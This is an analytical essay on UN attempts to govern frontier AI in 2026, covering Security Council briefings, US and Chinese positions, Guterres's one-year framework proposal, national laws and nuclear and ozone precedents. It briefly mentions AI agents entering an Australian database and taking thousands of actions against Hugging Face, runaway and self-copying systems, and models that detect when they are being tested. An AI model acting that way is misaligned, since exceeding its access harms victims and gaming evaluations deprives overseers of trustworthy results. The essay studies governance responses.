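The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. France argued that AI makes the knowledge needed for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. Unlike the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the Council can also discuss military AI.

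Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the four invited speakers wanted:

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats |
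| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to assess models and verify promises, common safety tests, and notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did, and more open-source AI |

All four wanted others to learn about incidents sooner. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, asked for the most. A complete record of an agent's steps would let outsiders check a developer's account of what happened.

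Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect such warnings are marketing. Large developers may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Neither motive makes the requests wrong, and independent experts had confirmed the behaviour that prompted them. Bengio said the companies had promised to slow down if they could, and that they could already do so.

### How the powers answered

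Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The day before, President Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted equal weight for development and security, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language dispatch. Supporting global governance in general commits China to little, since that position includes no specific duty for Chinese developers.

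Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The deputy ambassador also wanted to limit the talks to governments, which would exclude the four people who had just briefed the Council.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would put AI safety at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is small and includes both the United States and China. But it also works by consensus, so the United States could block the same proposals there that it blocks at the UN.

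On 25 September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. They planned a dialogue on AI for November. The Chinese statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details, as Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

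The White House had thus agreed in outline with China to one of the things the speakers had requested at the UN two days earlier. It seems to object more to making such rules at the UN than to cooperating on incidents. The channel links the two countries that are home to nearly all the leading developers, so it could be more useful than a universal channel for preventing a crisis between them. It does not help Australia, which is not a party and whose database an agent had entered.

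### Three years of debate without a decision

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the United States called the second formal meeting, in December 2024. Members also held informal meetings, including one on AI and hate speech.

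In September 2025, South Korea made an open debate on AI the main event of its Security Council presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Stimson Center reported that President Lee Jae Myung recalled that managing nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding. France's meeting followed a year later, and Guterres raised AI again at a November 2026 debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change.

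As far as the public record shows, none of these meetings led to a Council resolution or an agreed statement on AI. The closest they came was a joint statement at the end of 2025, which only four of the fifteen members issued, according to Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

Even a mention of technology in a text on another subject can be contentious. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Security Council members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks on issues including its wording on new technology. A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution but needs the agreement of all fifteen members.

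The debates have still had some use. They let Bengio address ministers twice, and the 2026 meeting led two company heads to say publicly what they thought governments should require. But a debate needs no agreement, which helps explain why Council presidents keep choosing the subject.

### Barbados and the one-year framework

The Special Summit on AI Safety took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported. The summit's main text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Developing countries have made the same request at nearly every UN meeting on AI.

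Guterres went further in his own speech, asking states to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with credible, independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He said states could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

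The next day he repeated the proposal to the Security Council, asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. According to Xinhua, he said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility.

Guterres's proposal does not specify who would draft the framework, who would provide the oversight, or what would happen to a state or company that ignored it. His envoy had already ruled out a treaty. No major power appears to have taken up the proposal by early December, and AFP's report in The Express Tribune called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream".

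The framework's November 2027 deadline is tight but possible for a non-binding text. States adopted the Compact three years after Guterres proposed it. They negotiated the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue in only seven months, but they had already agreed in the Compact to create both. They have no such prior agreement on the framework. The deadline falls in the session in which the General Assembly will review the Compact, so negotiators could make the framework part of that review. The consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue are the obvious place to begin.

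#### A new secretary-general

Guterres leaves at the end of December, and his successor takes office in January 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*. The UN had not yet chosen a successor when Guterres spoke in Bridgetown, but he said he would advise the next secretary-general that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

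Guterres can leave only advice, because his successor is free to drop the request. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council. A candidate who campaigned for global AI rules would need the United States not to use its veto there, so the winner is likely to be more cautious than Guterres was in his last year.

Whoever it is will also inherit a shortage of money. *At the U.N. General Assembly, Competition May Outdo Cooperation* (Gowan, Forti and Sekijima, 2026) describes recurrent financial shortfalls. *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) argues that Washington is pulling the organisation apart by supporting some functions and letting others wither. The American government voted against the Scientific Panel, so it is unlikely to choose AI governance as one of the functions it funds.

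The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, so they do not depend on Guterres in the same way, but they will lose a secretary-general who mentioned them in almost every speech on the subject.

### Shared evidence

The UN could lower frontier AI risk by giving all governments the same facts. This would work only if developers record what their models do, someone outside the company sees the records, experts assess them quickly, and governments act on what they learn.

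The Scientific Panel has shown that it can carry out assessments, publishing its brief on the Hugging Face incident two days before the Council met. Its weak point is that it has no right to see companies' records. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc, but it could do so only because, as the victim, it had its own logs.

Governments have not visibly acted on the evidence either. Barrot cited the incidents themselves as his reason for calling the Council together, and no government seems to have credited the panel's work for any rule or decision.

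The access problem can be partly solved without a treaty. Some laws already require developers to report serious incidents to public authorities. Those authorities could remove trade secrets from the reports and share them with the panel, which could then look for patterns across companies.

### Agreed baselines

A baseline is a minimum that every frontier developer must meet. For example, it could require developers to test whether a model can help someone break into a power grid, and to add a set of safeguards if it can. States would have to define which models the baseline covers, choose the tests, decide which results trigger which safeguards, and write these rules into national law.

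None of this has happened at the UN. States removed the aim of compatible safety standards from the Compact in 2024, and the Geneva summary did not mention testing. Demand for common standards has grown since then. Between September and November 2026, Guterres, Altman, Amodei and Miliband all asked for them, and signatories of the Paris Call promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

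No UN body has the job of drafting a baseline for frontier AI, so the process cannot start. If one were given that job, diplomats could limit the baseline to lasting duties, such as testing for certain dangers before release, and leave the fast-changing tests to technical experts. The network of government testing institutes could do that technical work if more countries joined it.

### Verification

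Amodei asked the Council for ways to check whether countries and companies keep their promises. Inspectors would need an agreed rule, tools to check compliance, access to the relevant computers and models, and somewhere to report a breach.

The UN has none of these for AI. Without a baseline there is nothing to verify, but getting access would probably be harder. Inspectors could identify a large training run by counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use, but they would have to test the model to find out what it can do, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A government could also keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military, because the Assembly's AI bodies cover only non-military AI.

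The channel between Washington and Beijing does not fill the gap. As announced, it lets each government tell the other about incidents but gives neither the right to check whether the other has left anything out.

### Pressure on companies

Guterres told the Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. National regulators can ground an aircraft, refuse a drug or close a reactor. The UN's civil aviation agency agrees on standards, and governments enforce them. Regulating AI the same way would require an agreed standard, which the UN does not yet have, as well as national laws that adopt it and regulators with the power to delay or withdraw a model.

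In theory, the Security Council could act faster by ordering states to make their developers test whether their models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It set a precedent in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep such weapons from non-state groups. The United States sponsored that resolution, but it now opposes international controls on AI and could veto a similar one.

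Publicity is the remaining form of pressure. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Journalists, investors and courts can quote that statement back to him, but the UN has no procedure for asking whether OpenAI has met his standard.

The Paris Call is the best evidence that the September meeting had an effect on companies. France organised both the meeting and the Call, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Call seven weeks after addressing the Council, and the Call partly credits the meeting. The effect is plausible but modest, since France had run an AI summit in 2025 without the Council's help and could have done so again.

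### What did constrain developers in 2026

Governments and one company placed limits on frontier developers in 2026, all of them outside the UN. The most abrupt came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it let return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Trump's June order on early access to models disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article concludes that the United States has a licensing system in practice.

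The main constraints compare like this:

| Constraint | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic | Withdrawal of its two most advanced models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluating models, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing safety frameworks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
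| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's own delay | Waiting at least six weeks to start training its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 |

The state laws are milder than the list may suggest. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum penalty for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is very little for the companies the law covers, all of which earn over $500 million a year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. Neither law was in force in 2026, so they could only influence companies preparing for them.

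The EU kept its requirements for the most capable models but postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's voluntary training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay by one company can make its own models safer but cannot slow its competitors.

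#### Whether any of it came from the UN

Given the dates, the UN can have had little influence on these laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the Compact existed. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, when the Scientific Panel had no members. Illinois's governor signed that state's law in July 2026, the same month the panel published its first report, so the report almost certainly came too late to affect the text.

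The preamble of the EU's AI Act cites two UN treaties, on the rights of children and of people with disabilities. Those treaties bind the states that ratified them, and lawyers had spent years working out what they require. The UN's AI texts have neither advantage yet, which may be why legislators cite them less often.

The American export controls came from a government that rejects the UN's role in AI. The reasons Amodei gave for slowing down concerned only his own company. He had heard Bengio tell the Council in September that the companies could slow down if they chose, and he did so two months later, but he was already calling for a slowdown in September. Altman and Elon Musk were too, according to The Express Tribune.

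### A forum for a crisis

Even if all of this is true, supporters of the UN track have a good argument. American controls protect American interests, and California's law protects Californians. A country whose hospital or power grid is damaged by a runaway agent has no vote in Washington or Sacramento, but it does have one at the UN, along with a panel of scientists it helped appoint. Governments want this. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's 2026 general debate, up from five in 2022.

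The argument also draws on the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until radiation set off alarms in Sweden. By 26 September, IAEA members had adopted two conventions, one of which requires states to give early notice of accidents that could affect other countries. They could move this fast because the agency already existed and its experts had written non-binding guidelines on the subject. Those guidelines, which few governments had followed, became the draft of a binding agreement.

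By this reasoning, a UN framework that states ignore in 2027 could still be valuable in 2029. A detailed text on reporting incidents, which all four speakers wanted, would help most. A framework of general principles would give negotiators little to use in an emergency.

### How the UN track could do harm

The UN's universal membership may be a strength poorly suited to frontier AI risk. Two governments have authority over most frontier developers, and the other 191 have little influence on how those companies train and test their models. A forum of 193 states also has to deal with capacity building, language, child safety and sanctions, and experience since 2024 suggests that negotiators give up frontier safety first.

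Critics can also argue that preparing for a Dialogue, a panel report and a Compact review takes up the time of the few officials in each country who understand frontier models well. Governments can cite these meetings as proof that they are dealing with the risk. Companies might do the same, and a vague UN framework could become an excuse for opposing stricter national laws.

Common testing might have a better chance in Washington if nobody described it as part of a UN framework. Kratsios told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", but the US president then agreed to an incident channel with China.

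There is little evidence that the UN has displaced other work. France hosted the Paris Call after leading the Council meeting, and Britain plans to take the subject to the G20. Both treated the UN as an extra venue. Many of the delegates in Geneva were diplomats and development officials who would not have been testing frontier models otherwise. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

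### The nuclear comparison

Barrot told the Council that the world must regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. The UN's early record on the atom is not encouraging. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. The United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous facilities, but the Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first. The commission achieved nothing, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

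The IAEA opened in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes IAEA inspections compulsory for most countries, took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bomb. On that schedule, an AI inspectorate with full powers would arrive in the late 2040s.

Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold to measure against. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. No such figure exists for AI, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Unlike plutonium, stolen model weights can also be copied any number of times.

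Another problem with the comparison, which its supporters seldom mention, is that compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they offer. An AI agency with the same terms would have full access everywhere except in the United States and China, where almost all the frontier developers are.

### The ozone comparison

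The ozone treaties are a more hopeful precedent for a framework that starts weak. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, states promised to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit any chemical. Thirty months later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals called CFCs. They have since tightened it many times, and every UN member has joined.

The Protocol worked for several reasons. Only a few companies produced most of the CFCs, and scientists could measure both the chemicals and the damage. Parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly. A fund paid for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Parties could also speed up agreed cuts for everyone without ratifying a new treaty.

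Frontier AI has few producers, and controls on advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A voluntary AI fund would be a weak version of the protocol's ozone fund. But nobody can measure loss-of-control risk the way chemists measured ozone, and companies have no substitute for frontier AI that offers the same benefits without the danger.

The greatest difference is political. The United States, then a leading producer of CFCs, pushed for the Protocol. It had already banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, and its manufacturers preferred limits that also applied to foreign rivals. American AI companies may come to want the same as state laws multiply. Altman and Amodei are already asking for common standards, but the US government is refusing them.

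Starting with a framework does not guarantee that limits will follow or that they will work. States adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added binding targets for rich countries in 1997, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

### The red lines deadline

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. More than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it at its launch. They wanted governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent body to carry out the agreement.

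The call suggested several possible red lines without settling on any, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons, on systems that copy themselves without permission, and on AI that impersonates people. Leaving the choice open made it easier for a broad group to sign, but gave governments no text to accept or reject.

With less than four weeks left, states have not begun to negotiate such an agreement. Some narrower limits predate the call. The EU bans certain uses of AI, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

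Even the red line with the longest diplomatic history, on autonomous weapons, has missed its target date. In 2023 Guterres called for a treaty by 2026, but on 24 November he was still calling for states to launch negotiations, according to Xinhua. He set a deadline of November 2027 for his wider framework.

Bengio also signed the call. He and Ressa now chair a panel whose rules forbid it to recommend red lines, although both can argue for them in a personal capacity.

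Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons probably has the best chance of becoming an international red line, because no government openly defends the practice. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons, so a new agreement would add something only if it required developers to take specific steps, such as testing each frontier model for the ability to help develop such weapons and withholding any model they cannot make safe.
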